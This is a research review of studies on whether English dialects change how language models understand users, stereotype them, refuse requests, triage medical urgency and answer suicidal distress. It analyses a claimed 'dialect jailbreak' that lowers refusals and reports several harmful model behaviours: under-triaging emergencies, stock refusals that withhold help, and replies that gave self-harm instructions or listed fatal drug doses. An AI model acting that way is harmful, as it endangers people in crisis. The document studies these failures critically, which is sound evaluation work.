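Of the three qualities that matter in a crisis reply, this study is most relevant to empathy. If the low warmth ratings carried over to crisis replies, an Indian English speaker might get correct advice in a cold tone. The comprehension gap could affect whether the assistant recognizes danger, but the study did not measure urgency or whether replies named a service.

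Newer models may have narrowed the comprehension gap. When both models were told to match the style of the message, GPT-4 scored 10% higher on comprehension than GPT-3.5, but its replies were also 18% more stereotyping. One speaker of African American English (AAE) felt "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE, so telling an assistant to sound like the person in distress could easily backfire.

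### Does dialect make models less accurate?

An assistant that misunderstands the facts of an emergency could do more harm than one with a cold tone. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy on three sets of questions with fixed answers: yes-or-no questions from Google users, science exam questions, and questions on academic and professional subjects. It used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in six dialects but left the answer choices and supporting text in standard English.

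The drops in accuracy were mostly small. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the three models, dropped 1.9 percentage points on the Google questions, 0.7 on the science questions and 2.3 on the academic questions when the questions were in AAE. For Indian English, it dropped 2.3, 1.2 and 2.7 points. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, dropped as much as 4.2 points for Indian English.

Pan and colleagues emphasize a more alarming figure, a drop of about 20%. It includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so it counts correct answers that become wrong but leaves out wrong answers that become right. The largest drop was 21.6 points, for Singaporean English in the smallest model.

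GPT-4o-mini answered 71.5% of the academic questions correctly in standard English. In Indian English, it missed 9.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, which alone would have lowered its score by about 6.6 points. Its score fell by only 2.7 points, so it must have gained about 4 points on questions it had missed in standard English. Any rewording would probably change some answers in both directions, so the 2.7-point drop is a better estimate of the average harm from dialect.

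Three grammar rules accounted for much of the loss: using "y'all," leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "it" where standard English has "there." In the American dialects, each rule alone could explain 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions where it applied. In a crisis, someone might write "It's some pills missing" to mean that some pills are missing, and a model could take "it" to refer to something.

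A loss of two or three correct answers in a hundred on exam questions may not carry over to emergencies, where it would be serious. Exam questions often depend on exact phrasing, while a crisis message may contain several clear signs of danger. Multi-VALUE changes grammar but leaves most vocabulary alone, so words like "chest," "sweating" and "pills" would remain. Pan and colleagues did not test full Scots, which also changes words, as in "sair" for "sore."

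Rule-based rewrites may also make dialect too easy for models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites research in which AAE written by people reduced accuracy considerably more than AAE produced by rules. The paper's own test used 100 excerpts from recorded interviews in which AAE speakers talked with Black interviewers they knew well. The models had to detect whether each excerpt contained any of five AAE grammatical features.

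De Timmerman and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed features and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it could reason before answering, but only 0.69 without it. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. Some recent models can identify AAE grammar well when told what to look for, but they may still misinterpret it when judging how urgent a message is.

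When the models had to continue the interviews, they all used less AAE than the human speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar preference for standard English in six other models, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered it most strongly. The AAE chest pain message also contains a double negative, "He won't go to no hospital." A reply in standard English is a failure only if the model also misses that the father is refusing to go.

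### Tenants, neighbors and roommates

Newer models still make the kinds of associations that Hofmann and colleagues found, although the effects can be small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with publicly available weights. They presented 260 statements in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked each model to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. For each adjective, they calculated:

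*q* = score(adjective, given the dialect) − score(adjective, given standard American English)

The score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. A *q* of zero means dialect made no difference. When the models judged AAE writers as neighbors, *q* averaged 0.215 for negative adjectives, which means those adjectives were about 24% more probable. The increase was about 22% for roommates but 3% for tenants. Nigerian Pidgin also made negative adjectives more probable in all three settings, while Nigerian Standard English made them less probable.

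The contrast between the two Nigerian varieties suggests that models respond to a variety's prestige, not just to where its speakers come from. Models might likewise respond better to educated written Indian English than to more stigmatized forms of it, but Abdullah and Orji did not test this. They also used a language model to write the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers then checked.

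As a baseline, researchers replaced the dialect statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these preferences. AAE also raised the probability of some opposite words together, such as "dirty" and "clean," which is hard to explain as a single stereotype. However, the direction was consistent across models, and all ten gave negative adjectives more probability for AAE writers as roommates.

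The study is weak evidence about crisis replies because it reused AAE tweets from the collection that Harvey and colleagues criticize and measured the probability of single words. Abdullah and Orji themselves note that such measurements have correlated only weakly with bias in what systems do.

### When dialect seemed to reduce refusals

Haq and Saldías (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They collected over 24,000 responses from two models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, and reported that dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero, while stating an identity increased them. They call this a "dialect jailbreak," meaning that dialect gets past a model's safety training.

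The models had to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of." Each fragment was worded the same in every version of the prompt, but in some versions the user first described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he stated no identity, and the request for a one-sentence response was in AAE, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English.

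Qwen refused nothing, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. It responded to 2,201 prompts in each condition.

| How the user made the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% |
| Standard English, "I'm White" | 20.7% |
| Standard English, "I'm Singaporean" | 18.8% |
| Standard English, "I'm Black" | 28.9% |

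African American English (AAE) did not reduce refusals compared with ordinary standard English. Gemma refused 119 AAE requests and 100 standard English ones, a difference that could be chance. Refusals were much less common for AAE requests than for requests that included the statement "I'm Black," but most of that drop seems to come from removing the personal description. Refusals also fell from 20.7% to 4.5% when the white user stopped describing himself, with no dialect involved. Only Singlish had clearly fewer refusals than standard English.

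Haq and Saldías counted as a refusal any response that failed to complete the sentence, including requests for the full prompt. Such evasions made up 1,705 of the 1,743 cases, and only 38 were outright statements that the model could not or would not answer. Asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is reasonable, but Haq and Saldías argue that a real need for clarification should not depend on who is asking. The gap between 28.9% and 20.7% suggests that Gemma treated the stated Black identity differently.

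They also report that, relative to the original Wikipedia text, responses to AAE and Singlish requests were slightly more negative in tone than responses to standard English. They interpret this as a loss of the caution that models normally show on sensitive topics. The differences were very small, at 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish on a 0-to-1 measure of negative wording.

### What would fewer refusals mean in a crisis?

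Whether fewer refusals would help depends on the request. Someone who describes their father's chest pain in dialect would get advice sooner if the model were less likely to refuse. But if dialect also made the model more likely to tell a suicidal person how many pills would be fatal, that could be dangerous, because withholding the number protects them.

Haq and Saldías count clarifying questions as refusals, but crisis counselors have to ask about immediate danger. A model that asked fewer questions when users wrote in dialect would look more helpful by this measure, yet it could miss a suicide attempt in progress. A model could also refuse to discuss a suicide method and still give excellent crisis support, so a refusal rate is weak evidence about escalation.

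Safety systems could also make opposite mistakes with the same dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, found that one safety filter flagged harmless AAE prompts too often while another missed harmful ones.

The design of the dialect requests limits what Haq and Saldías can show about real users. Every AAE request began with the same line, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this." This line differs from the standard English request in register as well as dialect, because "Yo" is a casual greeting and the standard version has no greeting. The AAE wording also contains a garbled phrase, "hit with a me." Gemma may have reacted to the dialect, the casual register, or the garbled phrase.

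Repeating the line with 2,201 different fragments gives a precise estimate of how Gemma responds to that line, but not of how it responds to AAE in general, because another AAE speaker's wording might have produced a different result. Haq and Saldías chose fixed wording because letting people write freely might have changed the difficulty of the task, and they acknowledge that fixed wording doesn't capture natural speech.

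A crisis message would also contain far more dialect. In this experiment, the model could ignore the opening line and still understand the Wikipedia fragment. Someone describing an overdose in AAE or Scots uses dialect to say what happened, when, and whether it is still going on.

### The main tests compared

None of the outcomes in this table is a direct measure of urgency or of whether a reply names a usable service.

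| Study | Varieties compared with standard English | Models | Outcome | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | AAE | 12, up to GPT-4 | Judgments of character, jobs and criminal cases | Worse for AAE |
| Harvey and colleagues | AAE, Indian and three others | Amazon Rufus | Wrong or unsure answers | More wrong answers for AAE, Indian and Singaporean English |
| Fleisig and colleagues | AAE, Indian, Scottish and five others | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Native speakers' ratings | Worse on average; no extra stereotyping for AAE |
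| Pan and colleagues | AAE, Indian and four others | Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy on fixed-answer questions | Mostly small losses |
| Abdullah and Orji | AAE and two Nigerian varieties | Ten open-weight models | Probability of negative adjectives | Slightly worse for AAE and Nigerian Pidgin; mixed for Nigerian Standard English |
| Haq and Saldías | AAE, Singlish | Gemma-3-12B; Qwen-3-VL-8B refused nothing | Refusals and evasions | Little difference for AAE; fewer for Singlish |

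## Does wording change how urgently a model sends people to medical care?

There seems to be no published study that describes the same emergency to a model in standard English and in African American English (AAE), Scots or Indian English, then compares how urgently the model recommends care. One may still exist, particularly for Scots or Indian English or in the medical journals. The main dialect tests didn't include emergencies, and there is almost no dialect in the medical tests that come closest to this question.

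Two studies have varied the language or its script, but neither compares varieties of English. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of replies to the English message and in none of the replies to the Hindi one, apparently because it inferred from the language where the writer lived. *Script Gap* (2025) concerns Indian languages written in their own scripts or in Roman letters.

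Other studies keep the message in English and change either how the patient writes or the patient's stated race and sex. Results for stated race can't substitute for results on dialect, because Hofmann and colleagues found that a model can describe African Americans positively and still judge writers of African American English harshly.

### How often ChatGPT Health misjudges urgency

A dialect gap would add to any mistakes a model already makes in standard English. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians decided whether each patient should stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department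 now. Each case had 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether the text included a remark that could sway the model, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than emergency care 51.6% of the time. A referee pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that this figure comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, in five of 32. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but advised waiting, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

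After the referees questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses, so the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health does well when the danger is obvious but can do badly when it lies in how the illness is developing. The father with chest pain and heavy sweating probably belongs with the obvious cases, although the main test included no clear heart emergency.

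ChatGPT Health also gave advice that was too urgent. For patients who could safely stay home, this happened in 65.6% of responses when the case included only symptoms. The rate was 4.7% when the case also included test results, vital signs or examination findings, which people typing from home rarely have.

The patient's stated race had no statistically significant effect. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If ChatGPT Health under-triaged 10% of white patients, the rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 5% to 46% within that interval. The study therefore can't rule out a large racial gap in either direction. It also didn't test dialect, because the researchers deliberately kept the writing style the same in every version of a case.

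Of the four factors, only the steering remarks had a clear effect, and they mattered only in borderline cases, where the physicians considered two neighboring levels of urgency reasonable. In those cases, a remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, and about half of the changes were toward less urgent care. If dialect has an effect, it might also be largest in borderline cases, so a test that used only textbook emergencies could miss it.

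ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels, which limits how far the results extend to ordinary use, because in a normal conversation it might give more conditional advice. Most versions of a case also received the same answer, so the 960 responses contain much less independent information than responses to 960 unrelated cases would. OpenAI says the product can help people learn how urgently to follow up with a clinician but is not for diagnosis or treatment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, including advice about whether to seek urgent care.

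*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later test of general assistants on respiratory questions, found fewer cases of under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 responses to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. This study tested different products on different cases, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health has improved.

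### Typos, capitals and "colorful" language

In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested in *The Medium is the Message* whether details with no medical meaning change a model's advice. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer cases that each included a patient's message. They altered each text in nine ways, from adding typos to making the language more "colorful," meaning more dramatic or colloquial. They gave the texts to GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The smaller Llama 3 model then coded whether each answer, including its own, told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

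Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the researchers subtracted this variation. If repeating a message changed five answers in 100 and rewriting it changed 12, the effect of rewriting would be seven percentage points. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for advice to manage at home.

| Change to the text | Advice changed in either direction | Changed toward managing at home | Changed toward managing at home, wrongly |
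|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All uppercase | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the column before it.

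The paper's headline figure, a 7% to 9% shift in advice about managing at home, counts changes in both directions. The average shift toward managing at home was about five percentage points, and about four points involved patients who should have received more care.

Some of the pattern is hard to explain as a judgment about the writer. Removing capital letters moved advice toward home care by 5.2 points, while typos moved it by only 1.0, which could be chance. Overall accuracy on these questions also stayed about the same. Gourabathina and colleagues say they set out to show that answers change, and do not claim that a particular alteration will reliably shift answers in one direction. Their results are better evidence that the models were unstable than that they consistently took some writers less seriously.

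The large effect of colorful language is the most relevant finding for dialect because it involved the patient's choice of words. But a language model wrote those versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals and may also have changed how serious the symptoms sounded. An AAE or Scots version of a message should keep the severity the same.

The researchers also removed all signs of gender from the text and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The quality of advice differed between patients the model guessed were male and those it guessed were female. The study doesn't establish that the guess caused this difference, but the result suggests that a model's advice can vary with an identity nobody has stated. A model might likewise infer race from dialect, such as "he won't go to no hospital."

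None of the nine changes introduced a dialect. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology. Those errors would represent Indian English poorly, since its speakers may be fluent and spell perfectly.

### Comparing the models with physicians

Some changes in wording might reasonably change a doctor's advice too. To find out, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five models the same three questions about managing at home, seeing a clinician and using medical resources. They altered the text by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the language colorful or uncertain. They defined the correct answer as the majority view of three physicians who read the original text.

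This time, the models erred in the opposite direction. Most recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the text frequently made this worse. Qwen2.5-32B was a partial exception. On the question about managing at home, it recommended less unnecessary care than several other models, but under some alterations it missed more patients who needed care.

The most useful comparison covers only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after rewriting. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over the four alterations.

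| Who answered | Accuracy on original texts | Change after rewriting, all three questions | Change after rewriting, whether to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points | −16.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points | −12.5 points |
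| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points | −0.2 points |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original texts but less consistent when the texts were rewritten. So a model can do well on a standard medical test and still respond badly to people who write differently.

The paper also gives larger figures for colorful language alone, including a drop of about 10 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen. These are less reliable because the researchers rewrote the tone of only two of their four sets of cases but compared the results with a baseline from all four. The physicians' accuracy on managing at home fell too, from 85.4% to 78.5%, which suggests that the models' accuracy dropped partly because those two sets were harder.

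Several differences may explain why the 2025 study found a shift toward less care and the 2026 study a tendency toward more. The studies tested different models. In 2025 the models wrote free-form replies that the smaller Llama 3 model interpreted, while in 2026 they answered yes or no. The earlier study also focused on changes that reduced care. "Colorful" language was milder in 2026, when the rewriting instructions called for a few words such as "really" and "very," so that one patient's arms "really sometimes hurt" after a sneeze. Emphasizing a symptom could reasonably lead to more cautious advice.

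The contradiction makes it risky to predict whether dialect would make a model's advice more or less urgent. If models respond to unusual wording by recommending more care, AAE speakers might get more urgent advice than they need. All five models in the 2026 study predate the current generation, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

### Informal wording and health literacy

A message can be informal without suggesting that the writer lacks medical knowledge. A nurse might text "dad's clammy n his chest pain's going down his left arm," and someone who knows little about medicine might write a formal letter. To separate formality from apparent medical knowledge, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 medical questions in formal and colloquial language, with high or low signs of health literacy, in English and Chinese. The high-literacy versions used accurate medical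 terms and gave clear context. The low-literacy versions asked for the same information in less technical, less organized language.

The researchers also varied how each question opened and whether it cited a medical authority or acknowledged that the assistant was not a doctor. They gave the resulting 4,320 prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse answers. On the main measure, its scores matched human scores exactly in 82% of a sample and were within one point in the rest.

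| Problem with the answer | Effect of low-literacy wording | Effect of colloquial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out medical substance | +0.117 | −0.003 |
| Incomplete | +0.099 | −0.015 |
| Lacks usable next steps | +0.078 | −0.039 |

Low-literacy wording made all three problems worse. Colloquial wording had almost no effect, except that the answers gave slightly more usable next steps. The assistants rarely avoided a question or buried the answer in disclaimers. Reviewers with medical training found no factual errors in 230 sampled answers, but the answers to low-literacy questions left more out.

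The effect was consistent but small. An increase of 0.117 is equivalent to about 12 in 100 answers becoming one point worse while the rest stay the same. The choice of assistant mattered far more, with Llama's answers averaging 0.79 points worse than DeepSeek's.

These results suggest one way dialect could weaken a reply even if informality alone does not. Someone who writes "he sweating a lot" may know the signs of a heart attack well, but a model that treats AAE grammar as a sign of low health literacy might give them a simpler answer with fewer details. Xu and colleagues didn't test any dialect, so this is a guess.

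They also excluded suicide, self-harm and acute crises. Their questions were about topics such as the age limits for a vaccine or how osteoporosis develops. Leaving out a next step could do much more harm in an emergency than in an explanation of osteoporosis. But a short answer is often better in an emergency, and the main instruction is simple enough that the assistant may include it however the person writes.

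### Can instructions prevent the loss of information?

Xu and colleagues then tried instructing the assistants to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adapting the language to the user. Each response had to include a direct answer, a plain explanation, signs that the person needs professional care, and next steps, without boilerplate disclaimers, empty reassurance or unexplained referrals.

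On the measure of missing medical substance, Claude improved by 0.184 points, or about 8%, and Qwen by 0.128, or about 6%. Llama and GPT-5.4 improved less. DeepSeek got worse by 0.054 points. Its score worsened on 892 of the 4,320 prompts, improved on 683 and stayed the same on the rest. So developers can't assume that instructions that help one assistant will help another.

These averages include every kind of wording. They show that most assistants gave fuller answers overall, but not that the gap between high-literacy and low-literacy questions narrowed, since an assistant could improve equally on both.

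The instructions would also need changes before anyone used them for emergencies. Their rule against referrals without a substantive explanation makes sense for a question about vaccines, but a response about the father with chest pain should say "Call an ambulance now" before explaining why.

### Stated race, sex and language

Several studies have changed a patient's stated identity in hospital-style records. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, took records from an American emergency department and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

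The biases differed from the pattern of under-triage that studies have found among human nurses. No model treated white men as the most urgent group. GPT-4o-mini gave white men an average level of 3.05, compared with 2.58 for Black men and 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well may have caused this, but they didn't test that explanation.

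Asking a model to reason step by step before answering removed the statistically significant racial differences in two Claude models but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons by default, showed no significant differences by race or sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed little bias even without a reasoning step, so reasoning is not the only thing that matters.

A patient's stated language can also affect how urgently a model sends them to care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports results for patients whose records identify them as English speakers or as non-English speakers who need an interpreter. In one set of results, the interpreter label shifted 17.05% of cases toward more urgent care and 8.81% toward less urgent care, while the English label shifted 4.83% toward more urgent care and 14.20% toward less.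 For a model given extra training (fine-tuning), the two labels had nearly the same small effects.

These studies use records that a hospital worker might write, which state the patient's race or language and describe the symptoms in standard medical English. A message written in dialect indicates the writer's identity less explicitly, and the model also has to interpret unfamiliar grammar. A model that gives Black patients higher priority when the record states their race could still misread "been" in a message from an AAE speaker.

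### Advice after a real conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) come closer to how people actually write by using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. After each conversation, they added an identically worded question about whether to seek medical attention for a symptom. They repeated this with 102 medical questions and measured the probability that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to "yes."

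Both models recommended medical attention more often to most groups of non-white users than to white users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity. One might expect the opposite pattern if models took stigmatized groups less seriously. However, both models also recommended it less often to older people, and Qwen3 recommended it less often to non-binary users than to men.

Llama 3 gave significantly different answers to Black and white users on almost half of the medical questions. But Kearney and colleagues had selected the questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence can change the answer. With thousands of conversations, even a slight difference in probability can be statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't mean that Llama 3 would give Black and white users different advice about half of all symptoms, and it provides little evidence about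 obvious emergencies.

It is also difficult to tell whether the models reacted to people's grammar and vocabulary or to something else in the conversation. The original project had asked some people to discuss their values or something controversial. If one person had talked about religion and another about distrust of drug companies before each asked about a persistent cough, a model might give them different advice because of the topic, even if their English was identical. Some people may also have stated their race or nationality, and the history includes the chatbot's earlier replies, which can influence what a model says next.

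Kearney and colleagues accounted for the general type of conversation and the chatbot used, but they didn't separate writing style from topic or stated identity. The vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results are not a test of AAE. The medical question itself never varied, so the models didn't have to understand symptoms described in another variety of English.

The study is still useful evidence that models don't always under-triage people from stigmatized groups. It also raises a problem for dialect research, because a single-message test would miss the effect of anything an assistant may have inferred about the user from earlier conversations.

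### Health conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which found 15,555 health conversations in ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any scored reply received 3 or less.

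By that measure, 21.5% of health conversations were high-risk in India, 20.6% in Nigeria, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The type of question mattered most. Between a third and two-fifths of conversations about symptoms were high-risk, compared with about a tenth of conversations about general health information.

Age made little difference to the share of health conversations that were high-risk. Gender also made little difference, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Women in Nigeria asked about a child or other dependent in 11% of their health conversations, compared with 1% for men, which could account for some of the gap but not all of it. When the judge also considered what users had revealed about their health in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

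The high-risk category is broader than under-triage because it also includes problems such as unsafe doses. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found that in 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. The share was 61.3% in the Indian sample and 19.4% in the Nigerian one, but each country's sample contained only about 30 high-risk conversations, and people in the two countries asked about different things.

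These national differences can't be attributed to Indian or Nigerian English, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared countries, ages and genders, and their main results don't separate conversations by language or variety of English. Someone in India might write in Hindi, in a mixture of Hindi and English, or in English close to the international standard. The study also had no comparison group in a country such as the United States or Britain.

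The high-risk rate rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Newer models may have received different questions, so the increase doesn't prove that they gave worse advice, but it does mean that researchers shouldn't dismiss older findings by assuming each new model is safer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have published their safety ratings along with users' ages and genders. To find out whether Indian English speakers received weaker advice, someone would still have to label the variety of English in each conversation and compare users who described similar symptoms.

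## Does dialect change the response to suicidal or emotional distress?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant responds differently to the same suicidal message in standard English and in a stigmatized dialect. Searches of preprints and of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no such study. The closest study, from November 2026, changed only what writers said about their identity. Other studies measure how assistants respond to distress in general, or how well models recognize emotion in African American English (AAE). They make a dialect gap plausible, especially when someone only hints at suicide, but none shows that one exists.

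### How well do assistants respond in standard English?

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. They didn't sort the messages by dialect, but the examples they published are in standard English. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis, 380 expressed suicidal thoughts and 139 described self-harm. Five models answered every message three times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). A reply to a suicidal message scored 5 only if it was warm, checked for immediate danger, offered local services and followed up. A reply that showed care but left out the key safety steps scored 3.

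| Model | Suicidal thoughts: replies scoring above 3.6 | Suicidal thoughts: harmful replies | Self-harm: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 98.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 88.3% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.4% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was rarely harmful, but it often gave a stock reply that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help the person needed. Most of Grok 4 Fast's replies were good, but some gave instructions for self-harm after a brief caution.

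The published version of *Between Help and Harm* (2026) compares the scores of its model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with those of two human experts. The judge came within one point of a human's score for 84% of the replies, while the two humans came within one point of each other for 95%. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the five models being judged, but it gave its own replies the lowest average score.

A reply can also be kind but offer little specific help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each message disclosed one of seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and coded the reply before continuing. Nearly all of the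 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, and only 14% invited the client to keep talking.

The odds that a reply named a specific resource were 40 times as high when the client disclosed a past suicide attempt as when the client expressed hopelessness. For example, if the model named a resource in 5% of its replies to hopelessness, it would name one in about 68% of its replies to a past attempt. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the client disclosed more, and by the seventh message an invitation was about a sixth as likely as at the start.

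These results look much worse than the near-universal referrals in Nepal and colleagues' audit, but that audit tested newer chatbots and used scripts that opened with a current wish to die or something more serious. Hopelessness alone is a weaker signal, and a therapist wouldn't necessarily respond to it with a hotline number either. Dialect can more easily affect a reply in these less clear cases, where the model sometimes names a resource and sometimes doesn't.

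### When people only hint at suicide

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models had trouble with indirect messages. In one, the writer had drafted a "farewell letter" and asked what else to do before they were "gone." GPT-4o-mini responded as if the person were leaving a job, with a checklist that included updating LinkedIn and preparing for an exit interview. In another, someone asked how much nonprescription medicine would be fatal. Llama 4 Scout listed doses for several drugs and gave the poison helpline only at the end.

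These examples are alarming, but the researchers don't give a separate failure rate for indirect messages, so we don't know how common such replies are. People find ambiguous messages difficult too. When four experts sorted 206 messages into types of crisis, each pair agreed on 58% to 72% of them. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time.

Other research is consistent with these findings. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots generally agreed with clinicians when the risk was very low or very high, but failed at intermediate levels. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* notes that people often express suicidal thoughts through idioms, slang, jokes and metaphors, which AI can miss.

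### An unpredictable crisis banner

The wording of a message can also affect the safety features shown with a reply. In their test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded when it displayed a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 crisis line. One case described a 27-year-old patient who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had "thought about taking a lot of pills." The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results.

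Normal blood test results are irrelevant to whether someone will take an overdose. ChatGPT Health's written advice in both versions was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians considered this acceptable, though they would also have accepted advice to go to the emergency department.

The researchers then added more suicidal scenarios, for a total of 14 vignettes, and the banner appeared for only four. It appeared for one of the six vignettes that involved active suicidal thoughts and a specific method, and for three of the other eight. In Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, one of the senior researchers describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk." The comparison is too small to establish that, but the evidence that the banner was unpredictable is much stronger.

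In ten of the vignettes, the banner never appeared, whatever the patient's stated race and gender. In the case of the 27-year-old, whether it appeared depended entirely on the blood tests. So stated identity made no difference in cases where an irrelevant change to the text could. The test didn't vary dialect, which also changes the text.

### Why hints could be harder to recognize in dialect

A model may treat a direct statement of distress as only a hint when it is written in dialect. In AAE, "done" before a verb marks a completed action, so "I done took them pills" means the overdose has already happened, while "I'm finna take them" means the writer is about to take them. In Scots, "I've been greetin aw nicht" means "I've been crying all night." An Indian English speaker who writes "I am having too much tension" could mean anything from ordinary worry to serious distress.

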